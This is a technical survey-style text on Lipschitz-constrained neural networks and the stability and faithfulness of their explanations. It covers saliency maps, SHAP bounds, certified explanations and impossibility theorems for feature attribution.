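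An unrestricted network can lower its loss by scaling up its output. Suppose a network has to separate the inputs 1 and −1 and computes $f(x)=wx$. Its cross-entropy loss at $\tau=1$ is 0.313 for $w=1$ and 0.007 for $w=5$, and keeps falling as $w$ grows. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives this loss to zero in an unrestricted network, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. When they trained such a network on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights rose fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on new digits stayed at about 99%.

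A 1-Lipschitz network can't reduce its loss this way, so the temperature or the margin determines what it learns. A low temperature or a large margin rewards high scores, which the network can reach only by using its full slope to separate the classes. It may then ignore small groups of unusual examples. A high temperature or a small margin rewards correct decisions even when the scores are close to zero, which improves accuracy but allows a more irregular boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and found that they could trade accuracy for robustness in this way with all three losses they tried.

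Even a slope of exactly 1 would not guarantee a meaningful saliency map. If we replace the output of an ordinary network that has a jagged decision boundary with the signed distance to that boundary, the new function is 1-Lipschitz, makes the same decisions and has a gradient that points exactly along the line to the nearest adversarial example. If the original network's adversarial examples looked like noise, the new saliency maps will too. Training also has to put the boundary well away from the examples, which the hKR loss encourages by separating the averages and imposing a margin.

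It is unclear how much each ingredient contributes in practice. Unlike the unrestricted networks, the OTNNs have bounded layers, use GroupSort2 instead of ReLU, and train on hKR instead of cross-entropy, but Serrurier and colleagues did not test these changes separately. On ImageNet they set the margin to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 500, so the hinge had far more weight than the transport terms on which the two propositions depend.

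Fel and colleagues' networks were 1-Lipschitz but not OTNNs, which suggests that the hKR loss isn't necessary for some of the improvement. The Lipschitz limit may not always be necessary either. In one test, each image contained a digit beside a meaningless block. For an ordinary network, 44% of the most important pixels were in the block. For an OTNN, less than 1% were, but the same was true of an unrestricted network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet, however, adversarial training left alignment with people unchanged at 0.33. The most informative comparison would be a 1-Lipschitz network with an OTNN's layers but an ordinary loss.

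### Monotonic Lipschitz networks

Designers can also use a known constant to guarantee that a network is monotonic, one of the constraints that Rudin recommends. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, physicists on the LHCb experiment at CERN, start with a network $g$ whose output changes by at most $\lambda$ when any one feature changes by 1. They choose a set $S$ of features and compute

$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in S}x_i.$$

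The slope of $g$ in each feature is at least $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda x_i$ for each feature $i$ in $S$ raises the slopes in those features to at least 0, so increasing one of them can never lower the output. The other features can raise or lower the output, and all features can interact.

The three physicists aim to constrain the network as little as possible, so during training they rescale a weight matrix only if its norm exceeds the limit. They also have to choose $\lambda$ large enough to allow the slopes that the task requires.

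LHCb adopted such a network to help choose which collisions to record in real time during the run that began in 2022. Many of the particles its physicists study travel a measurable distance before they decay. The physicists don't want the network to reject a particle because it travelled further than those in the training data, so they make the output monotonic in features such as distance travelled. The Lipschitz bound also limits how much a small error in the detector's measurements can change the score. Users learn the direction of some effects from this design, but they need another method to find out how large the effects are or how the features interact.

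### The cost for classifiers

In theory a 1-Lipschitz classifier can match any unrestricted one, but existing networks don't always do so. Serrurier and colleagues report that their OTNN reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75% for the unrestricted ResNet50. Doubling the OTNN's parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. On images of cats and dogs, the OTNN reached 96% and the unrestricted network 98%, and on images of clothing the two were equally accurate.

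Results on faces are harder to compare because many labels are rare, but the OTNN is sometimes clearly less accurate. It detected 80% of the people wearing glasses and correctly rejected 89% of the others, while the unrestricted network detected 96% and correctly rejected nearly 100%. OTNNs also take three to six times as long to train, although they run at about the same speed afterwards.

Network size may explain part of this disadvantage. *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that a network needs many more parameters to fit data with a small Lipschitz constant than to fit the same data without any smoothness condition. Rescaling the output doesn't avoid this, because it changes the values the network was supposed to fit. For a classifier, the corresponding requirement is a margin that is large relative to its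 Lipschitz constant.

A small Lipschitz constant limits the error on new inputs. If the true function has constant $L_g$ and the network has constant $L_f$, de Oliveira and colleagues show that the error on an input at distance $d$ from the nearest training example is at most $(L_f+L_g)\,d$, plus the error on the training data and any noise in the labels. With both constants equal to 1 and a distance of 0.1, the first term is 0.2. But when there are many features, the distance to the nearest example shrinks slowly as examples are added. For $N$ random examples with $n$ features, their error bound shrinks in proportion to $(\log N/N)^{1/n}$, so halving it with ten features takes over 1,000 times as much data.

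Researchers usually judge 1-Lipschitz classifiers by certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the Lipschitz bound proves that no change up to a chosen length could alter the decision. The certificate requires almost no computation. For two classes, it is the absolute value of the score, $|f(x)|$.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best results so far. They keep the matrices orthogonal by restricting each training step, and they trained networks with up to two billion parameters. The table gives results for their largest network on each dataset, where lengths assume pixel values between 0 and 1:

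| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Certified, length 36/255 (%) | Certified, length 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with synthetic training images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

On the full ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for input changes of length 36/255. The best earlier network in the comparison reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million parameters and synthetic training images. The improvement was larger for changes of length 1, where a separately trained network had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier design.

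These lengths are small. A change of length 36/255 could alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps or, if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, alter each by less than one step. Even for changes this small, the proof fails for more than a quarter of the images that the ImageNet network classifies correctly.

The ImageNet results also confirm that the training loss affects accuracy as much as the Lipschitz constant does. Serrurier and colleagues' larger OTNN, with only 50 million parameters, was 13 percentage points more accurate than Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network. Both are 1-Lipschitz, but the OTNN was trained with a very small margin, while the larger network was trained for certified accuracy. A user who wants certificates has to give up more accuracy than one who only wants a 1-Lipschitz network.

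Larger networks may narrow the gap. When Hu and colleagues made the layers four times as wide, certified accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with changes of length 1, rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 gave no improvement.

Limiting only the constant also restricts the choice of layers more than one might expect. OTNNs replace ReLU and the usual normalisation layers. Hu and colleagues go further and drop ordinary convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's opposite edges joined, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign, without blending any pixels. Averaging each pixel with the next, for example, turns a row of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros, making it identical to a blank row. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels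 by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. It also omits attention, whose constant is difficult to control, though other researchers have built transformers with a Lipschitz bound.

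## What a Lipschitz network guarantees about its explanations

OTNNs had steadier saliency maps than unrestricted networks in most tests, but these results do not guarantee stability. A guarantee would limit how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly, for every input. Whether a small Lipschitz constant provides that limit depends on how the explanation is computed.

### Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

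The need for a guarantee became clear when researchers began to attack explanations on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the change $\delta$ to an image that would alter its explanation $I$ the most:

$$\max_\delta\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two explanations, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, and the predicted class has to stay the same. Their algorithm took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased $D$. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear region and gives no such direction, so they computed the steps with a smooth activation and then tested the altered image on the original network.

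Ghorbani and colleagues tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs. For all three, even random changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255 left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes altered the attributions far more, and one moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that most affected it, and on average only two of the top five examples remained.

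A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME and SHAP explanations for a linear classifier and a small neural network, each with two inputs. The explanations were stable for the linear classifier, but the scores for the network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Since the explainers were the same in both cases, this suggests that the network caused much of the instability.

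Ghorbani and colleagues come to a similar view. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the original image and at the altered one, and the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. To first order, a change $\delta$ alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single smooth unit, $S(x)=g(w^{\mathsf T}x)$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign alters each gradient score by the fraction

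$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^{\mathsf T}x)}{g'(w^{\mathsf T}x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ equal entries, this sum is $\sqrt d$, or 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. Many tiny changes therefore add up to a large one.

However, the fraction is the same for every input, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking doesn't change. An attack can rearrange a saliency map only if the network has at least two units with different weights. In deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the explanation is often nearly at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction, so protecting the prediction may do little to protect the explanation.

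### Astuteness and the bound for SHAP

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, try to derive stable explanations from a stable network. They measure distance with the $p$-norm, $\|v\|_p=(\sum_i|v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is ordinary length when $p=2$. The astuteness of an explainer $\phi$ is

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\mathbb P\Big[\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p\le\lambda\|x-x'\|_p\;\Big|\;\|x-x'\|_p\le r\Big]$$

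for two inputs drawn at random from the data. If $A_{r,\lambda}=0.9$ with $\lambda=2$, then for 90% of the pairs within distance $r$, the explanation changes by at most twice as much as the input.

They describe the network in the same way. It is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant $L$ and failure probability $\alpha$, if

$$\mathbb P\Big[|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|_p\;\Big|\;\|x-x'\|_p\le r\Big]\ge1-\alpha.$$

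The ordinary condition is the case $\alpha=0$, required for every pair.

The proof for SHAP is easiest to follow when $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ everywhere. Let $x_S$ be the input $x$ with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced by 0, and let $C_S$ be the Shapley weights, which add up to 1 for each feature.

1. Write out the change in the score of feature $i$ and group the terms that use the same set:
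$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')=\sum_{S\not\ni i}C_S\Big(\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big]-\big[f(x_S)-f(x'_S)\big]\Big).$$
2. Replacing the same features of $x$ and $x'$ by 0 can't move the two inputs further apart. Each square bracket is therefore at most $L\|x-x'\|_p$ in size.
3. There are two brackets and the weights add up to 1, so $|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le2L\|x-x'\|_p$.
4. A list of $d$ numbers, each at most $m$ in size, has a $p$-norm of at most $d^{1/p}m$. Therefore
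$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_p\le2\,d^{1/p}L\,\|x-x'\|_p.$$

SHAP then has an astuteness of 1 at $\lambda=2d^{1/p}L$. In the probabilistic version, its astuteness is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta\ge\alpha$ accounts for the network's behaviour on inputs with missing features.

### How loose the bound is

For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with $p=2$ and $L=1$, the bound is $\lambda=2\sqrt{784}=56$. When the input changes, the network's output can change by at most the distance between the two inputs, but the theorem allows the explanation to change by up to 56 times that distance.

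Most of this factor comes from step 4, which assumes that all 784 scores change by the maximum at once. SHAP scores can't do that, because they have to add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on a blank image. A more careful calculation removes the dependence on the number of pixels. Let $D(S)=f(x_S)-f(x'_S)$, which is at most $L\|x-x'\|$ in size, and let $a$ be any list of $d$ numbers with length 1. Collecting the Shapley average by set instead of by feature gives

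$$\sum_i a_i\big[\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\mathbb E_{|S|=k}\Big[(\bar a_S-\bar a_{\text{rest}})\,D(S)\Big]+\bar a\,D(\text{all}).$$

Here $\bar a_S$ is the average of $a$ over the features in $S$, $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other features, and $\bar a$ is its average over all of them. For a random set of $k$ features, the difference between the first two averages has a root-mean-square size of at most $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}\,/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$. Added up over all $k$, these sizes come to less than $\pi\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$, and $\bar a$ is at most $1/\sqrt d$. For 784 pixels the total is below 3.2. Choosing $a$ to point along the change in the explanation turns the left side into the length of that change, so

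$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le3.2\,L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For a network that is 1-Lipschitz on every input, exact SHAP scores are thus about 17 times more stable than the published bound guarantees.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that if an explanation changes by at most $L_E$ times the change in the output, and the output by at most $L$ times the change in the input, then no constant smaller than $L_EL$ can in general bound the explanation's change relative to the input's. The proof uses an explanation that consists of a single number, so it doesn't rule out the tighter bound for SHAP. That bound depends on SHAP producing many scores whose sum is constrained.

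### Feature removal and RISE

Khan and colleagues prove similar bounds for two other kinds of explainer. The simplest removes one feature at a time and records the difference in output, $\phi_i(x)=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }i)$. This difference has two terms, like each Shapley difference, so it has the same bound of $2d^{1/p}L$. RISE hides random sets of features and averages the output over the cases in which feature $i$ is visible. Each RISE score has only one term, so its bound is $d^{1/p}L$, though they prove this only for $\alpha=0$.

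For feature removal, 56 is almost exactly right. Suppose every feature of $x$ is at least $t$, and $x'$ is reached by a step of length $t$ spread evenly over the features. Setting any single feature to 0 moves the input by at least $t$, so a 1-Lipschitz function can take the value $t/2$ at $x$ and $-t/2$ at $x'$, and almost exactly the opposite values once a feature is removed. Each score then changes from about $t$ to about $-t$, and the whole explanation moves by 55.96 times the length of the step.

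RISE also needs a factor that grows with the number of pixels. For example, the function $f(x)=\|x\|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but if RISE hides half the pixels on average, moving from a black image to a uniform grey one of length $t$ raises every score by about $0.71t$ and moves the explanation by about $20t$. All the scores rise equally, though, so a normalised heat map would show no pattern at either brightness.

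In the experiments, RISE was consistently the least astute of the three explainers, even though it has the smallest bound. Its scores are average outputs rather than differences between outputs, so a change in the network's overall output changes all of them. Users therefore can't choose an explainer by comparing the bounds.

Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), gives a bound with no dimension factor for the explainer EVA, which examines the inputs within a radius $r$ of the one being explained. When the input moves by up to $r'$, the explanation changes by at most $4L(r+r')$. The bound still allows a change of $4Lr$ at $r'=0$, so for very small steps it is weaker than a Lipschitz condition.

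### Behaviour on altered inputs

All three explainers run the network on inputs with missing features, which may look like nothing in the data. A network can be perfectly smooth on real inputs and erratic on these. Suppose that $x_2$ is always at least 1 in the data, and that the network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sin(100x_1)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_2).$$

The output is 0 on every real input, so the network satisfies the probabilistic condition with $\alpha=0$ and any positive $L$. But setting $x_2$ to 0 gives an output of $\sin(100x_1)$. The SHAP scores are $\tfrac12\sin(100x_1)$ and $-\tfrac12\sin(100x_1)$, which fluctuate rapidly even though the output is constant on real inputs.

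For SHAP, Khan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the data distribution also covers the altered inputs. They show that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if real inputs almost never contain a feature that is exactly 0. Images of handwritten digits don't meet this condition unless someone first shifts the pixel values, because most of their pixels are black and stored as 0.

They state that the theorem for feature removal needs no such assumption, but the same function is a counterexample. The score of $x_2$ is $-\sin(100x_1)$, which is far from stable. Their proof assumes that the output changes more between the two intact inputs than between the two altered ones, but here it changes less.

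This is a good reason to build the Lipschitz bound into the layers. The bound then holds on every input, including those that only an explainer would create, and the theorems need no assumption about the data. An estimate of $L$ from real examples doesn't provide the same guarantee.

### What the experiments measured

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a high, a low and no Lipschitz constraint on its weights. For all three explainers, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of $\lambda$ when the constraint was stronger. The effect on test accuracy was as follows:

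| Constraint | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 49.7 |
| Low | 96.9 | 49.1 |
| High | 80.9 | 32.8 |

The low constraint reduced accuracy very little, but the high one prevented the network from fitting even its training data, where it classified 78.8% of the digits correctly.

Khan and colleagues also compared measured astuteness with the lower bound from their theorems, averaging each over a range of $\lambda$. The measured value was always higher, as the theorems require. SHAP scored 0.994 against a predicted lower bound of 0.553 for a two-layer network on MNIST, and 0.945 against 0.184 for a support vector machine on simulated data. They accept that the bound could be tighter.

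These scores are weak evidence of resistance to the attacks that began this line of research, because astuteness is a probability over random pairs of real examples, which almost never consist of an image and its maliciously altered copy. An explainer could score 1 and still fail every test by Ghorbani and colleagues. Khan and colleagues also set $r$ to the median distance between training examples, so half of all pairs counted as similar.

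Another problem is that astuteness depends on the scale of the network's output. SHAP scores are linear in $f$, so dividing the output by 10 divides every score by 10. If the explanations of two inputs differed by 5 times the distance between the inputs, they now differ by 0.5 times that distance, and the pair that failed the test at $\lambda=1$ now passes. But, as with saliency maps, the relative scores stay the same, so a user learns nothing new. A network that always outputs the same number has SHAP scores of zero and therefore perfect astuteness.

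Scale probably accounts for part of the measured improvement, because limiting the weights limits how large the outputs can get, and the astuteness test uses the raw scores. A network that can't fit its training data under the high constraint is likely to give flatter outputs and therefore smaller attributions. The low constraint is harder to judge, since it left accuracy nearly unchanged and may have removed some real irregularities. Khan and colleagues could have separated the two effects by dividing each network's explanations by their average length before comparing them.

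Measures based on ranking, such as the instability scores for OTNNs, avoid the problem. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that $p$-norm distances between explanations don't match what people perceive, and propose measuring whether the most important features stay the same.

### Gradients need a second condition

These theorems guarantee nothing about plain saliency maps, because the stability of those maps depends on the gradient's Lipschitz constant $\beta$, not on $L$. For example, $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines a gradient explanation as locally stable if the gradient is Lipschitz within a radius $r$, changing by at most $\delta$ times the distance.

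Integrated gradients has the same weakness, although it averages slopes over many points. An example is $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which is also 1-Lipschitz, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. At the input $(1.01,\,1)$ the first feature is larger along the whole path, so the scores are $(1.01,\,0)$. At $(1,\,1.01)$ they are $(0,\,1.01)$. The inputs are only 0.014 apart, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other. SHAP gives $(0.51,\,0.50)$ at the first input and $(0.50,\,0.51)$ at the second. Its scores change little because it uses the network's outputs, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast those can change. Integrated gradients uses slopes, which can jump.

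Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, and conclude that robust models automatically give robust explanations. This conclusion is fair for SHAP on a network with a small Lipschitz constant. For gradient explanations, it holds only if "robust" means that the model's gradient changes slowly.

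### Stability and faithfulness

An uninformative explanation that never changes has an astuteness of 1 even at $\lambda=0$. An explanation's stability is therefore useful only to the extent that the network's own behaviour is stable.

One inequality makes the relation precise. Let $t(x)$ be the quantity that an explanation should report, such as the true gradient, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation given. By the triangle inequality,

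$$\|e(x)-t(x)\|+\|e(x')-t(x')\|\;\ge\;\Big|\,\|e(x)-e(x')\|-\|t(x)-t(x')\|\,\Big|.$$

The left side is the total error at the two inputs. It must be large if the explanation changes much less or much more than the truth. The true slopes of $|x|$ at $-0.01$ and $0.01$ differ by 2. An explanation that changes by at most 10 times the change in the input can differ by only 0.2 between these points, so its errors there add up to at least 1.8.

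An explanation that is less stable than the network can thus become more faithful by becoming more stable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that an explanation's worst-case error near an input is at least the difference between its sensitivity and the model's. Once the explanation is as stable as the network, faithfulness and stability conflict. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness and robustness as separate losses, balanced according to the task. It also points out that an explanation's robustness depends on the explanations for other inputs, so nobody can judge it from a single case.

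### Smoothed saliency maps

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, shows what the trade-off looks like in practice. The average is itself a gradient, that of the smoothed function

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+z)\big],$$

where each entry of the noise $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $f_\sigma$ also has a Lipschitz gradient. Its second derivative in any direction $v$ of length 1 is

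$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(v^{\mathsf T}\nabla f(x+z)\big)\big(v^{\mathsf T}z\big)\Big].$$

The first factor has size at most $L$, and the second has average size $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant $\beta$ is at most $0.8\,L/\sigma$. For $|x|$, the bound is exact at zero.

A known Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees that the smoothed saliency map is stable. With $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, moving the input a distance of 0.01 changes the smoothed map by at most 0.08, however many pixels the image has. The same formula applies to an unrestricted network, but its $L$ may be so large, or so hard to compute, that the guarantee is useless.

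However, the map now describes $f_\sigma$ instead of $f$. The classifier with a ripple of $0.1\sin(100x_2)$ had a saliency map dominated by the irrelevant second feature. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.05$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths, so the map shows only the first feature. This helps someone studying what separates the classes, but it hides whether tiny changes in $x_2$ can fool the network.

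Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse a related trade-off between stability and closeness to the original map. Maps are stable if networks trained on different samples of the same data give similar maps for the same image. Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on instability that falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, and an upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and original maps that grows in proportion to $\sigma$. The second bound requires a smooth activation, because smoothing can otherwise change the slope sharply even when $\sigma$ is very small. For example, the slope of $|x|$ just above zero is 1, but the smoothed slope there is close to 0.

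In their main experiment, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 most important pixels in each network's map. The overlap is the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either set. They set $\sigma$ to 15% of the range of pixel values:

| Networks compared | Method | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
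| Different training images | Gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Different training images | Integrated gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Different training procedures | Gradient | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin (a transformer) | Gradient | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Smoothing roughly doubles the overlap, at least, but it remains low. An overlap of 0.122 means the two maps share about 109 of their 500 most important pixels, compared with about 57 before smoothing. These networks were unrestricted, so the experiment can't show whether a Lipschitz bound would have made smoothing more effective.

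### Certified explanations

A certificate covers a single explanation and gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter a stated property of that explanation. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) certify the set of the $k$ most important pixels in a class activation map (CAM). A CAM is a heat map for convolutional networks whose last convolutional layer is followed by averaging and then a linear layer. Its value at each location is the sum of the last convolutional layer's activations there, weighted by their importance for the predicted class.

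Their algorithm, CORGI, takes a proposed radius and computes a lower and an upper bound on every value in the heat map. If the smallest lower bound among the top $k$ pixels is at least as large as the largest upper bound among the others, no change within that radius can alter which pixels are in the top $k$. CORGI then searches for the largest radius that passes this test.

Gu and colleagues tested the certificate on a four-layer network that classifies traffic signs. For one "no entry" sign and $k=15$, the certified radius was 0.0009 per pixel. An attack of size 0.002 replaced one of the 15 pixels, and an attack of size 0.07 replaced 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, then 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness step, so the certificate covers no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could store. The attack of size 0.002 is also smaller than one step. It shows that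 the true radius for this sign is at most about twice the certified one, so the certified radius is small mainly because the heat map is fragile.

For two classes of signs, the smallest successful attack was typically 4.7 or 5 times the certified radius. Gu and colleagues excluded nine images with ratios above 20 from these figures. CORGI took about a minute per image and works well only on small networks. A looser criterion, which lets the original top pixels fall slightly in the ranking, gave larger radii.

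They also prove a certificate that uses Lipschitz constants directly. For a pixel $i$ in the top $k$ and a pixel $j$ outside it, let $g_{ij}$ be the difference between their values in the heat map and $L_{ij}$ the local Lipschitz constant of that difference. The set can't change within the radius

$$r=\min_{i,j}\frac{g_{ij}(x)}{L_{ij}}.$$

Gu and colleagues didn't test this formula, because the available estimates of $L_{ij}$ were either very loose or very slow to compute. In a network with 1-Lipschitz layers, the constants would be known without any search. Each value in the heat map is a weighted sum of activations with the same weights $w$, so the difference between two values has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2\,\|w\|$, and the certified radius is at least the smallest gap divided by $\sqrt2\,\|w\|$. As with certified decisions, rescaling the output does not change the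 radius. The method also needs no Lipschitz gradient, because a class activation map uses activations instead of gradients. An experiment with OTNNs or LipNeXt would show whether the radii are large enough to be useful.

For unrestricted networks, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies attributions using only the ability to run the explainer. It treats an attribution as a label for each pixel, such as important or unimportant, and runs the explainer on many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a pixel gets the same label in a share $q>\tfrac12$ of the copies, the standard argument certifies that majority label within a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $q=0.9$, the distance is 0.32. The certificate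 covers the majority label, not the original map, so this method too gains stability by explaining a smoothed version of the network.

On tables of meaningful features, certified regions can be much larger. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds. One of their cards explains a refused loan. The advice is to raise the applicant's savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and it stays valid for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists who else would get this advice: similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. The model is a decision tree, whose regions are simple boxes. For SHAP, Günther and colleagues suggest reporting how much the scores vary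 nearby and whether they relate to the prediction at all. Strong interactions between features can make the scores unrelated to the prediction even when they are stable.

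## Whether an explanation can be informative if nothing is assumed

An explanation can be stable, and even certified, without answering the user's question. Two popular kinds of explanation are attributions and claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Theorists have proved that both can fail completely unless the user assumes something about the network or limits the method.

### Complete and linear attributions

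People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) gives the example of researchers who studied the admission rules for cancer trials. They took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

The theorems cover any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

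$$\sum_j\phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

The baseline can be a dataset or a single point, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever $f$ is a sum of functions $f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j the same score as it would for $f_j$ alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

For an additive function, these two properties determine every score:

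$$\phi_j(x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

The score compares the curve's value at $x_j$ with its average over the baseline, so it doesn't depend on whether the curve is rising or falling at $x_j$.

### A counterexample with one feature

Suppose the input is $x=3$, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether raising $x$ slightly would raise the output. Consider the function

$$f_{\text{up}}(x)=-\tfrac12x+\tfrac32\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

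Let $f_{\text{up}}$ be a function that falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, then rises with slope 1 and passes through 0 at $x=3$. Let $f_{\text{down}}$ be the same function with its sign reversed. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline, $x=0$, and at the input, $x=3$, so both get a score of 0. But raising $x$ from 3 raises $f_{\text{up}}$ and lowers $f_{\text{down}}$. A function that does not depend on $x$ also gets a score of 0.

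Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test between two hypotheses about how the network behaves near $x$. The specificity of a test is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis, over all networks for which it is true. The sensitivity is the same quantity for the second hypothesis. For every rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, they prove that

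$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

In the example, a user who sees a score of 0 has to treat both functions alike. If she answers "falling" with probability $p$, she is right about $f_{\text{down}}$ with probability $p$ and about $f_{\text{up}}$ with probability $1-p$. These probabilities sum to 1, and a coin toss also achieves $0.5+0.5=1$, so no rule that uses only this score has a better guarantee than guessing.

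The general proof works the same way. It fixes the function's behaviour near $x$, extends the function outwards in a straight line, and chooses the slope to give the baseline average any desired value. Any score is then compatible with any local behaviour. The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and the model class to contain these piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of moderate size do.

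Restricting the network to be additive doesn't avoid the problem, since a function of one feature is already additive. But readers of an additive model can see the whole curve for each feature, which contains far more information than one score. A linear model does avoid the problem, because its slope is the same everywhere. In a monotonic network, the direction of the effect is known before computing an attribution.

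The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule could still work for most networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore study a simple random family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, they prove that the score has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. For example, let $a=1$ and $n=2$, and suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The slope at $x=1$ is 1, but the score is $0-0.6=-0.6$.

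### Whether a small Lipschitz constant helps

Both functions in the counterexample are 1-Lipschitz. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the class contains only Lipschitz piecewise linear functions, but they don't work out how small the constant can be. For a single baseline point, the example shows that it can be any positive number $L$, because multiplying both functions by $L$ gives them a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and leaves both scores at 0. More generally, a function that rises at the full rate $L$ throughout a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ can share a score with one that falls at that rate, provided the baseline is at least $2\delta$ from the input.

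Knowing the Lipschitz constant makes some scores informative. Suppose $L=1$ and the function has slope 1 or −1 throughout the range from 2 to 4. The output can change by at most 2 in either direction between the baseline and $x=2$, so the score at $x=3$ lies between −1 and 3 if the function is rising there, and between −3 and 1 if it is falling. A score of 2 therefore proves that the function is rising, which no score could do without a bound on $L$. But scores between −1 and 1 remain ambiguous, and one ambiguous score is enough for the theorem.

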